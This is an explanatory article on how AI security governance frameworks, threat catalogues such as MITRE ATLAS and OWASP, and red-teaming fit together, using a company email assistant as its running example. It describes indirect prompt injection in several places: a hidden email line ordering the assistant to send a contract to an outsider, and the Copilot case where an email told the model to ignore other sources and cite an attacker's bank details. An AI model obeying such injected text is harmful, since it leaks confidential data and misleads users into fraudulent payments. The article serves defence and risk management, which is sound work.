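# How AI security governance frameworks, threat catalogues and red-teaming fit together

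## What governance frameworks, threat catalogues and red teams each do

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with deliberate attacks on AI systems, meaning attempts to extract secrets from them, corrupt what they do or put them out of service. Organisations divide the work among governance frameworks, threat catalogues and red teams. Governance frameworks are documents that set out the duties, decisions and controls an organisation should have in place, including who must do what and to what standard. Threat catalogues describe how attackers target AI systems, in structured public lists of known attacks or the weaknesses they exploit. Red teams attack a particular system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether it can withstand attack.

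Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. The assistant reads each employee's incoming mail, searches the company's documents for anything relevant and can send messages in the employee's name. For example, it can summarize the mail that arrived overnight, or find a supplier's contract and reply to the supplier. The company rents the model from a developer, and its own programmers wrote the software that connects the model to the mailboxes and the document store.

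### Who uses each, and what comes out

The people accountable for the assistant, such as a head of security, a risk committee or the manager who approves the launch, use a governance framework to write a policy and a risk register. One such framework is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The register lists what could go wrong, who owns each item and what the company has decided to do about it. One entry might record the risk that an outsider gets the assistant to disclose documents, with the head of IT as its owner and a requirement to test the assistant before launch. The entry doesn't show whether the assistant would actually disclose anything. These frameworks also rarely describe the attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a review of the field for the Japan AI Safety Institute, found that specific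 attack methods were generally beyond the scope of published guidelines on risk management and secure development.

Engineers, security analysts and testers use the threat catalogues. The assistant's builders would probably start with two: MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and the list of critical weaknesses in LLM applications from OWASP, an international security organisation. From these they would list the techniques, or ways an attacker reaches a goal, that could affect a system that reads and sends mail. Because the catalogues are general, the list doesn't establish whether any of these techniques would work against this assistant.

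A red team attacks the assistant itself and reports what it tried, under what conditions, and what resulted. The report is for the people who have to fix the assistant and the person who has to approve it. If no attack succeeded, the report shows only that this team did not get in with the time it had, and someone else still might. Knowing how to run such an exercise is different from knowing the attacks. The Japanese institute has also published a red-teaming guide, which Kiribuchi and colleagues say explains how to plan, prepare and conduct the exercise and includes attacks only as illustrations. Their own overview fills this gap by describing eleven types of attack.

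Threat modelling, the older practice of working out on paper how an attacker could compromise a system, divides the work differently. Its four standard questions are what the system is, what can go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the job was good enough. A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine pairs each question with published frameworks for AI. It reasonably matches ATLAS and the OWASP lists to what can go wrong, and it matches the NIST framework to whether the job was good enough. Managers can use a framework to set the standard for "good enough", but someone still has to measure whether the work meets it, and the scheme doesn't include the red team that would do this.

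### The vocabulary of risk

An asset is anything of value to an organisation. NIST's glossary entry *asset* includes intangible things such as information and reputation. For the email assistant, these are the contents of the mailboxes and the document store, and the company's reputation with everyone the assistant can write to.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could harm an asset. Here, the threat is that an outsider sends an email worded to make the assistant hand over a contract. A weakness, which security people mostly call a "vulnerability", lets the threat succeed. The assistant has at least two. The model cannot reliably tell the company's orders from orders in somebody's email, and the software around it allows messages to any address. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs the harm. For instance, the company's programmers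 could add a rule that holds back every message to an outside address until an employee approves it.

Risk combines these. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines it as typically a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to occur. A threat alone includes no such estimate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a threat as something that might cause damage, without indicating whether it will. The same weakness can therefore create very different risks. An assistant that can search only the canteen menus and one that can search the payroll may run on the same model with the same flaw, but the flaw could do more harm in the second, which justifies more spending to protect it.

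NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. With the approval rule in place, a malicious email could still get the assistant to send the contract to a colleague who should not see it, and a hurried employee could click "approve" without reading. Someone with authority has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it. If nobody does either, the company accepts the risk by default, without knowing how large it is.

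Weaknesses also occur outside the software, and NIST includes faults in governance structures among them. An obvious one at this company would be having nobody with the authority to switch the assistant off. Risk ratings go out of date. Attackers respond to controls by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which NIST calls threat shifting, and the organisation and its systems change too. NIST therefore treats any risk assessment as valid and useful only for a limited time.

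### Prompt injection

The malicious email is a case of prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a CV, so the attacker needs no access to the system. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes almost the same case, in which an assistant that handles email automatically receives a message ordering it to forward something.

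An attacker with no account or password could target the company's assistant by emailing an ordinary-looking query about a supplier's invoice. Lower in the email, perhaps in white type on a white background, the attacker adds an instruction for the assistant to find the current contract with that supplier and send it to a given address. When an employee asks for the morning summary, the company's software builds a prompt, the text that goes into the model, by joining the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the full text of the new emails. The model processes all of it as one stream. If its output then contains a document search and a command to send, the software executes both, as its programmers designed it to, and the employee may see only a summary.

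Schneier places this in an old family of attacks that make a computer treat data as instructions. In the best-known example, SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the similarity but calls the comparison dangerous, because people who know SQL injection expect its remedy to work on prompt injection too. That remedy, the parameterised query, works because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can put a visitor's text where the engine will never execute it.

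An LLM has no such slot. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, which includes both the company's instructions and the attacker's line. Researchers have tried to separate the two by building detectors for injected text, training models to put the operator's instructions first, and marking which passages are data. David C accepts that some of this makes attacks harder, but he has little faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. He sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

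If that is right, the company cannot solve the problem by buying a product, and the sensible course is to limit what a deceived assistant can do. David C cites a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the email assistant could neither search the documents nor send anything while a stranger's message was in the prompt, but answering strangers from the documents is half of what the company wanted it for. Management has to decide how much usefulness to give up for how much safety, and a threat catalogue will not settle that. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

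### Why a test yields a rate

The same LLM may also respond differently to the same email, ignoring the hidden line one time and following it the next, because the software that runs the model usually picks each token partly at random.

Tests of ordinary software often give a yes-or-no answer. If a tester confirms that a login form passes the visitor's text through a parameterised query, SQL injection can be ruled out for that form. If a tester sends the email assistant the same malicious message fifty times and it obeys three times, the weakness exists, but the useful result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts under stated conditions that reach the attacker's goal, which here is 6 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues caution that such a figure applies to a single session and may not be repeated, so only a series of runs gives even a rough benchmark. They add that the attempts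 have to suit the application. Questions about banking are a fair test of a bank's chatbot, but a score from unrelated questions can mislead.

Even a low success rate can leave a substantial risk, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If each email had a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the rest, the probability that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who can see what failed may well do better than that.

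The Infosecurity Magazine article concludes that security staff can give only statistical assurances for AI, which is a little too strong. The rule that holds outside messages for approval is ordinary code, so a tester can look for ways around it much as in any other program. David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards like this, which do not depend on how the model responds. Results will still vary somewhat, because an employee decides which messages to approve.

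### Where the three kinds of work come from

This division of work is older than the current concern with AI. WTOP (2026), citing the World Economic Forum, reports that the US military helped to popularise red-teaming during the Cold War, using "enemy" teams to challenge strategies and defences and expose weaknesses before a real adversary could. According to The CyberWire, groups of computer scientists working for the US government spent more than a decade trying to break into sensitive machines and succeeded every time. In 1971 the Air Force contracted James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, a forerunner of Unix. His 1972 report described a method that is still the basis of penetration testing, in which authorised intruders search for flaws.

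The term "red-teaming" is still used loosely. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) applies it even to people who only play devil's advocate. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reserves it for exercises that don't use known threat intelligence (current information on particular attackers and campaigns), and calls the imitation of a known attacker "adversary emulation". Many people use "red-teaming" for both, so anyone commissioning a red team would benefit from asking which one they will get.

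Governance frameworks for AI follow the pattern of management standards for information security. NIST published its guide to risk assessment in July 2002 and replaced it with a revised edition in September 2012. Between the two editions, in March 2011, NIST described a four-part process for federal agencies and contractors: framing risk, assessing it, responding to it and monitoring it. Framing comes first because it includes deciding how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and assessors need that decision to have something to compare their findings with.

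Newer American documents of this kind use the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute, so the term does not imply superhuman ability. The president's science adviser has until late November to propose a new definition, which could change that. Older documents keep their wording, but official names have begun to change. ExecutiveGov, for example, reports on guidance from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center.

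MITRE ATT&CK, the model for today's AI threat catalogues, grew out of a mock attack exercise. In 2013 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was recording mock attacks on its own desktop computers at Fort Meade, with a red team attacking and a blue team defending. Project leader Adam Pennington describes the exercise in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* (2023). Observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real intruders and asked it to adjust, but the two sides had no common language for describing how. The organisers then designed the next operations around records of real attacks and ended up with a spreadsheet of intrusion techniques.

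That spreadsheet became ATT&CK, which MITRE released to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques grouped under nine tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals. Strom and colleagues write that MITRE's own attacking team drew its scenarios from ATT&CK, and its defenders used it to measure how much they detected. They also warn against treating it as a checklist, because it documents known behaviour and covering every technique is generally unrealistic. ATLAS applies the same scheme of tactics and techniques to attacks on AI systems.

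## Using a governance framework to assign duties and set requirements

The main purpose of a governance framework is to make sure that somebody answers the less obvious questions about every AI system in the company. Managers could have written the risk register's entry on disclosed documents without a framework, because that danger is easy to see. They are less likely to ask unprompted who may switch the assistant off, or what happens when the developer replaces its underlying model.

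### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after developing it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework is voluntary. It covers harms of every kind, including unfair and unsafe decisions, so security is only one part of it.

The framework divides the work among four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's habits, and it is where the company's management decides who approves the launch and who can switch the assistant off. In Map, the team describes the system and its surroundings and works out what could go wrong. The team would record that the assistant reads text from strangers and can also send messages, a combination that accounts for most of its risk. Measure covers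 testing and analysis, and the team then acts on the results in Manage, which can mean fixing a problem, accepting it or calling off the launch. Govern applies throughout the other three, and the functions don't have to follow a strict order. If a test shows that calendar invitations also reach the model, the team has to return to Map and correct its description of the system.

NIST breaks the functions down into 72 subcategories, each describing a result in about a sentence. Under Measure 2.7, the subcategory that deals most directly with security, an organisation should evaluate the system's security and resilience and document the findings. It doesn't specify a method, a number of attacks or a pass mark, so the wording would fit both fifty malicious emails sent in an afternoon and a three-month exercise by hired specialists.

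Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still current, though the agency is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not affect the security material, but NIST may make other changes in the same revision. In April 2026, NIST also announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

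### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST is preparing a more detailed document for security alone. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST's general guide to managing security risk. The CSF has 106 subcategories under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. For the email assistant, Identify includes listing the mailboxes and document stores it can reach, and Protect includes limiting them. Detect includes noticing that it has started sending out contracts at night. Respond includes shutting it down, and Recover includes bringing it back safely.

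In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the framework's 106 subcategories and add what is different about AI. They assume that the reader already has a security programme. Where they see no difference, they say that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a security team doesn't have to devise separate measures for AI.

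They sort their advice into three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses. The authors' examples include tools that filter, summarise and write email, so the assistant belongs here.
- Defend is about using AI in the organisation's own defences, for instance to sort through security alerts.
- Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write more convincing phishing emails.

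Each subcategory gets a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each focus area. Understanding legal and contractual requirements is a 3 under Secure but a 1 under Defend, where AI tools may handle logs full of personal data. Knowing which of the organisation's activities depend on AI is a 1 under Secure. A 3 does not mean "low", because organisations are meant to consider every subcategory. The document describes the ranking as subjective, based on observations in the field and expert judgement, and expects organisations to reorder it to suit their needs. A manager can reasonably use the priorities to decide what to do first, but adding them up into a security score would be a mistake.

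The Profile is still a preliminary draft. Megas and colleagues released it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST (2026) then scheduled a working session for 28 April on changes to its elements and contents. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the Profile "sometime this summer", pending approval, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). It does not seem to have come out yet, as the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses the new federal vocabulary but still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Anyone who copies the draft's wording into a contract or an internal standard should expect to revise it.

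### Control overlays, ISO/IEC 42001, and the UK and EU requirements

The Profile describes results and mostly leaves the choice of controls to the reader. NIST plans to fill part of that gap with its control overlays for securing AI systems. Each overlay will select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adapt them to one kind of AI use. For example, control AC-6, least privilege, requires an organisation to give users and programs only the access they need for their tasks. An overlay could specify what that means for a program that reads mail from strangers.

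NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as producing text. The assistant would need the overlay for a single agent, but NIST has started with the one for predictive AI. After a concept paper in August 2025, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, but had not yet released the first full public draft. The overlays will be optional, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

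ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An organisation that follows it assesses its AI risks, decides which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it needs, and justifies leaving out the rest. It also audits itself, and its top management reviews the results. It can then pay a certification body to check this work. The auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records, but they do not have to attack the AI systems.

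The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is closer to an engineer's daily work. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and it assigns provisions to particular roles. Developers "shall" put a system through a security assessment before releasing it, and system operators "shall" test it before deployment. Both "should" use independent testers with relevant skills. The code is voluntary, so even the "shall" provisions are not legally binding. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

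The EU AI Act is law, but its main security duties fall on particular companies. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, that includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs crafted to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

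Neither article covers an ordinary email assistant, but the assistant would probably become a high-risk system if the company also used it to screen CVs. The Act's duties start on different dates, some of which the EU has moved, so a company has to check both whether and when a duty applies.

| Document | Legal force | Level of detail | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Outcomes | None required |
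| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Voluntary | Outcomes, with notes and priorities for AI | None required |
| Control overlays (in preparation) | Voluntary | Specific controls | None required by the overlays themselves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a customer's contract demands it | Management processes and a list of controls | Optional certification audit |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Specific provisions for each role | None required, though both recommend independent testers |
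| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Broad legal duties | Self-assessment for most listed high-risk uses, an outside body for some systems, and regulators' supervision |

Legally binding frameworks do not necessarily require more outside verification than voluntary ones. The EU AI Act allows many providers of high-risk systems to assess their own compliance, while a company that chooses to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification must undergo an external audit.

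Calling the Profile voluntary can also be misleading. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes it as voluntary "for most organizations". *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, published on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal articles, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the Profile as the benchmark for reasonable care. That is a prediction about a draft, but NIST documents have become requirements before. Federal procurement rules already oblige contractors to implement SP 800-53, as another Mondaq article points out.

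A regulator can also check an organisation's controls without certifying it. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The framework covers testing, auditability and independent challenge, so an examiner may ask a bank to explain why its controls exist only in a policy document.

### Choosing by role and jurisdiction

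An organisation's role determines what it can change. A deployer uses an AI system, an application builder connects a model to data and tools, and a model developer trains the model. The company with the email assistant is both deployer and builder, so it can rewrite the software around the model but cannot retrain the model.

A company that buys the assistant ready-made and only deploys it has the fewest technical options. It can still decide who uses the assistant and which mailboxes it may open, and negotiate the contract. The Govern and Identify parts of the Profile suit this work. A Mondaq summary of the draft highlights inventories of models, agents, access keys, datasets and permissions, and AI-specific terms in suppliers' contracts. For such a company, the most useful terms would probably be access to the supplier's test results and advance notice of any change of model.

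A builder needs more detail because its developers have to implement the requirements in code. EN 304 223 and the UK code are currently the best fit, even for a company with no British customers, because they are finished and written directly for builders. SP 800-53 supplies exact controls, but NIST did not write it with AI in mind, so a builder has to search the catalogue for the relevant ones.

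Model developers that sell in the EU have to look at Article 55 first. In the United States, there is also voluntary guidance for them, such as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

The EU AI Act can apply to a company based outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output. The company's lawyers should therefore begin with where the assistant's users are, what the assistant decides about people, and what existing contracts require. The company should choose a voluntary framework only after that, and familiarity is a good enough reason to choose one. A security team that already reports against the CSF can add the Profile to that work. A company that already holds the ISO certificate for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, will recognise the structure of ISO/IEC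 42001. Adopting several frameworks at once mostly means describing the same controls several times.

### From a requirement to a record

CSF subcategory GV.RM-02 reads: "Risk appetite and risk tolerance statements are established, communicated, and maintained." Risk appetite is the broad amount of risk an organisation will take to pursue its aims, and risk tolerance is a more exact limit on a particular risk. Megas and colleagues give the subcategory priority 2 under Secure. They advise organisations to include AI-specific risks in these statements and to revisit the statements often, because attacks and defences keep changing. They suggest no figures, so the company has to set its own.

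The framework first makes the head of IT, who already owns the disclosure risk, responsible for keeping it within the limit. The risk committee should set that limit, because the head of IT has a launch date to meet and would be tempted to choose whatever limit the assistant can stay within.

The committee bases the limit on the harm a leak would cause. The company cannot recover a contract once it reaches an outsider, so even a success rate of 1 per cent would be too high against an attacker who keeps trying. The committee therefore sets the limit at zero messages sent to outside addresses without an employee's approval. A document that reaches the wrong colleague does less damage, since the company can delete it and speak to the colleague, so the committee tolerates a success rate of up to 1 per cent for malicious emails in those cases.

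No control that relies on the model's judgement can guarantee a limit of zero, so the programmers put the approval rule into ordinary code between the model and the mail server. For internal messages, they restrict the assistant to documents that the employee using it can already open. They also add a filter for suspicious instructions, though they know it will miss some.

The head of IT writes the acceptance test before anyone runs it, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark to fit the result. Testers look for ways around the rule on outside messages. They might try a blind copy, a calendar invitation, or an internal mailing list that includes an outside consultant. If even one unapproved message leaves the company, the result is a fail.

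For internal messages, the testers send malicious emails and count how many succeed. Fifty failed attacks would prove little, because an assistant that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of withstanding all fifty (0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605). Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 299 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would send. The testers also put some bad messages in the approval queue and count how many of them the employees approve.

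If the assistant fails, the programmers can fix it and test again, or the company can launch it without document search. The head of IT can also ask the committee to raise the limit, but if the committee agrees, it has to do so in writing.

The record goes into the risk register. It holds the requirement, the owner, both limits, the controls and the test results, with the date and the exact versions of the model and software. It also names the person who accepted the remaining risk. The entry needs an expiry date too, and events such as a new model from the developer or a new tool for the assistant should end it early. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft of 22 October, describes how registers like this one feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, where senior leaders can weigh the assistant's risks against all the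 others.

### How framework use goes wrong

A company can complete all the paperwork in that example without writing the code to enforce it. The policy says employees must approve messages sent outside the company, and the register lists that rule as a control, but the software sends any message the model generates without waiting for approval. A reviewer who compares the documents with the framework will still find that they match.

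Checks of that kind are becoming easier. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports on a NIST draft from August 2026 that includes sample prompts for them. In one, a generative AI system compares an organisation's policies with the CSF's outcomes and marks each area as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not addressed. NIST stresses that its examples are not methods of assessment or assurance, and it wants qualified people to review the output. Review is needed because an AI system that reads only the approval policy could mark it as aligned even if the rule has never held back a message. Sending a message to an outside address to see whether it is held takes a minute and gives better evidence.

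Another mistake is to copy controls from a list without a threat in mind. The company might encrypt its mailboxes and make employees log in with a second device. Both are sensible, but neither protects against an instruction hidden in an email, because the assistant opens the mail with the employee's own legitimate access. The draft Profile is little help on this point so far. In each of the first seven rows of its Govern table, the Secure column cites only the supply chain entry from OWASP's list of LLM weaknesses. A reader who followed those references would learn about compromised components but not about prompt injection. The Profile does describe the references as examples and asks for better ones.

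Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, give some idea of how much general hardening helps. They scored the security controls of five open-source AI projects from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and build logs. They then used the links in MITRE ATLAS between attack techniques and mitigations to calculate how feasible each technique would be. Finally, they raised the same set of controls to the top score in every project and recalculated the feasibility.

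Their summary index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for the KServe project and from 324 to 266 for the Cassava Example project. In KServe, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from 2 to 9. The risk from the worst technique did not change, because the set did not include the controls that would have blocked it. These numbers come from the scoring rules and a hand-made mapping of mitigations to controls, since nobody attacked the projects. They still show that a summary index can fall while the worst risk stays the same, which matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

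An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that auditors found that a company's management system met the standard, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. The scope might include a product the company sells but exclude the assistant its own staff use. Goodwin Procter observes that customers, investors and regulators tend to view organisations that align with NIST's resources as more secure and resilient. That is a commercial reason to adopt a framework, but it is evidence about reputation rather than security. A customer who wants to know whether the assistant resists attack should ask which systems the certificate covers and which controls the company left out, and should also ask for the latest test report.

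Defenders of frameworks can reply that much of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of a framework, which is to direct work. A document that specified attacks would go out of date between editions. The Profile has been in draft since December 2025, a long time in this field. Megas and colleagues want technology-neutral recommendations and refer readers to ATLAS and OWASP for the attacks. Even Huang and colleagues, who complain that frameworks are primarily normative and leave too much to the individual assessor, consider them valuable for setting expectations and guiding oversight.

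The reply is right about the documents. GV.RM-02 would be a worse requirement if NIST had fixed a limit of 1 per cent for every AI system in the country. But the company still has to choose the limit, build the control and run the test, which are all harder than writing the statement.

There appears to be no evidence that adopting any of these frameworks reduces security incidents. Huang and colleagues do not try to predict incident rates, and the lawyers write about liability and reputation. A manager who wants money for a framework can promise the board clear owners and written limits, but has no good basis for promising fewer breaches. A fair comparison of companies with and without frameworks would be difficult. Companies that adopt them probably have larger security budgets to begin with, and a company that gets better at detecting incidents will record more of them, even when it suffers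 fewer.

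## Reading a threat catalogue and judging the evidence behind it

The acceptance test for the email assistant has pass marks but so far only a handful of attacks. The testers have to find the rest in the threat catalogues. ATLAS alone has about 170 entries. Some are based on laboratory experiments and others on crimes, and many concern systems quite unlike an email assistant. Testers who can't tell these entries apart will probably spend their budget on the wrong attacks.

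### What each source records

MITRE ATLAS lists what attackers do in a matrix, with a column for each tactic and the techniques that serve it underneath. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The two new tactics are AI Model Access, which covers how close an attacker can get to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing the attack. Microsoft's red team used both in a 2020 exercise. The team sent one of the company's own models enough queries to build a working copy, then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly. It used those inputs to get the real model to approve cloud resources it should have refused.

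OWASP lists weaknesses in applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, last updated in August 2026, covers models used as components of an application. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Both lists apply to the email assistant, which is a component when it writes a summary and an agent when it sends a message. Respan (2026), which sells red-teaming software, reports that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP recommends reading both.

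*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft of 9 November numbered SP 2400-102, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacks it covers include evasion (an input crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), privacy breaches and abuse. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. Anyone who needs settled definitions before then can use the previous edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

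A taxonomy of this kind is most useful for stating assumptions about the attacker. Two testers may both report a successful injection even though one could only send an email and the other had already read the assistant's standing instructions. Readers can see that difference if each report states the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.

Incident databases record particular events, such as the leak of a contract on a given day. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products, which researchers may have reported before anyone exploited them. Threat intelligence describes particular attackers. ATT&CK includes some of it, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 182 groups and 61 campaigns in version 20, released on 13 October. Threat intelligence goes out of date much faster than a description of a technique; for example, a warning about who is sending malicious invoices this week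 may be worthless in a month.

| Source | What one record describes | How it would treat the malicious email |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A way for an attacker to reach a goal | Indirect prompt injection, followed by theft through the assistant's own tools |
| OWASP lists | A weakness in an application | The model follows text from strangers, and the software lets it send messages |
| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack | An attack on a working system by someone who controls part of its input and wants confidential data |
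| Incident database | One event | The loss of one company's contract |
| Vulnerability database | A flaw in one product | A flaw in a named version of a commercial email assistant |
| Threat intelligence | A particular attacker or campaign | The people sending such emails and the companies they target |

### One ATLAS entry taken apart

MITRE classifies the attack in the malicious email as AML.T0051.001, "Indirect", one of three sub-techniques of AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* also lists direct injection, in which the attacker gives the model the prompt, and triggered injection, which a user's action or a system event sets off.

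*LLM Prompt Injection*, insidejob's republished copy of the entry, lists the tactic as Execution. In ATT&CK, that tactic covers running malicious code. The hidden line in the email plays the same role as that code, although it is ordinary English.

An ATLAS entry also links to mitigations and case studies. One mitigation for indirect injection is AI Telemetry Logging, which means keeping records that help staff identify unsafe prompts. Logging would help the company discover an attack but not stop it, so a team that only copied this mitigation into its risk register would still lose the contract.

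The case studies are often more useful than the definition. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect*, another copy of the ATLAS material, lists thirteen, dated from January 2023 to February 2026. The one closest to the email assistant is from August 2024, when researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Copilot's store included received emails.

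The researchers sent an email with two parts. The first was written like an answer to a question an employee might ask before paying a supplier, but it gave the attacker's bank details. The second told Copilot to ignore all other sources and cite the email as though it were an ordinary document. An employee who asked Copilot for the supplier's account number would get the attacker's instead, with a citation that made it look reliable.

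The attack did not require Copilot to send anything, because the employee would make the payment. Both limits in the company's acceptance test concern where messages and documents go, so the test would miss this attack, which puts false information into an answer. The testers should add this attack to the test.

### What the maturity grades mean

In September 2025, MITRE began to give each technique a maturity grade, which indicates the level of evidence behind its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

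- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The copies of the two entries list LLM Prompt Injection as Realized but the indirect version only as Demonstrated, and all thirteen of the indirect version's case studies are labelled "exercise". A manager who reads that criminals already use prompt injection should therefore ask which version is meant, because the indirect version, which threatens the email assistant, had weaker evidence, at least when these sites copied the entries.

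A technique that isn't rated Realized can still be worth defending against. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users narrow the matrix by maturity. A team that kept only the Realized techniques could drop indirect prompt injection, the most obvious attack on an assistant that reads email from strangers.

The grades also don't measure how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. A technique needs only one incident to be graded Realized. A grade doesn't show that an attack still works against the product in the case study, either. For example, one of the thirteen cases exploited a flaw in Google's Bard chatbot that Google has since fixed, but the technique remains in the catalogue.

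Any count of the catalogue's entries should name the release, because MITRE now publishes monthly. MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders gives 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (about 170 entries with sub-techniques included) and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also gives 35 mitigations but calls all 170 entries "techniques", so two people can quote very different totals for the same catalogue. The numbers have probably grown since May.

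Techniques and sub-techniques together rose from 112 to about 170 in eight months, but attacks did not necessarily increase at that rate, because much of the growth came from people writing down what they already knew. Cunningham and Dotter credit a collaboration between MITRE and companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The Microsoft exercise and all thirteen cases of indirect injection were carried out by researchers or red teams, so CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as real attacks on real systems is misleading.

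### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP ranks its entries, which makes its list easier to use than ATLAS but also easier to misuse. Until this year, the order came from a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, the project added 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, it identified 6,639 of the records (86 per cent) as detailed enough to use. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter. Project leaders told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that with more weight on the records, a single noisy year of data could override practitioners' collective judgement.

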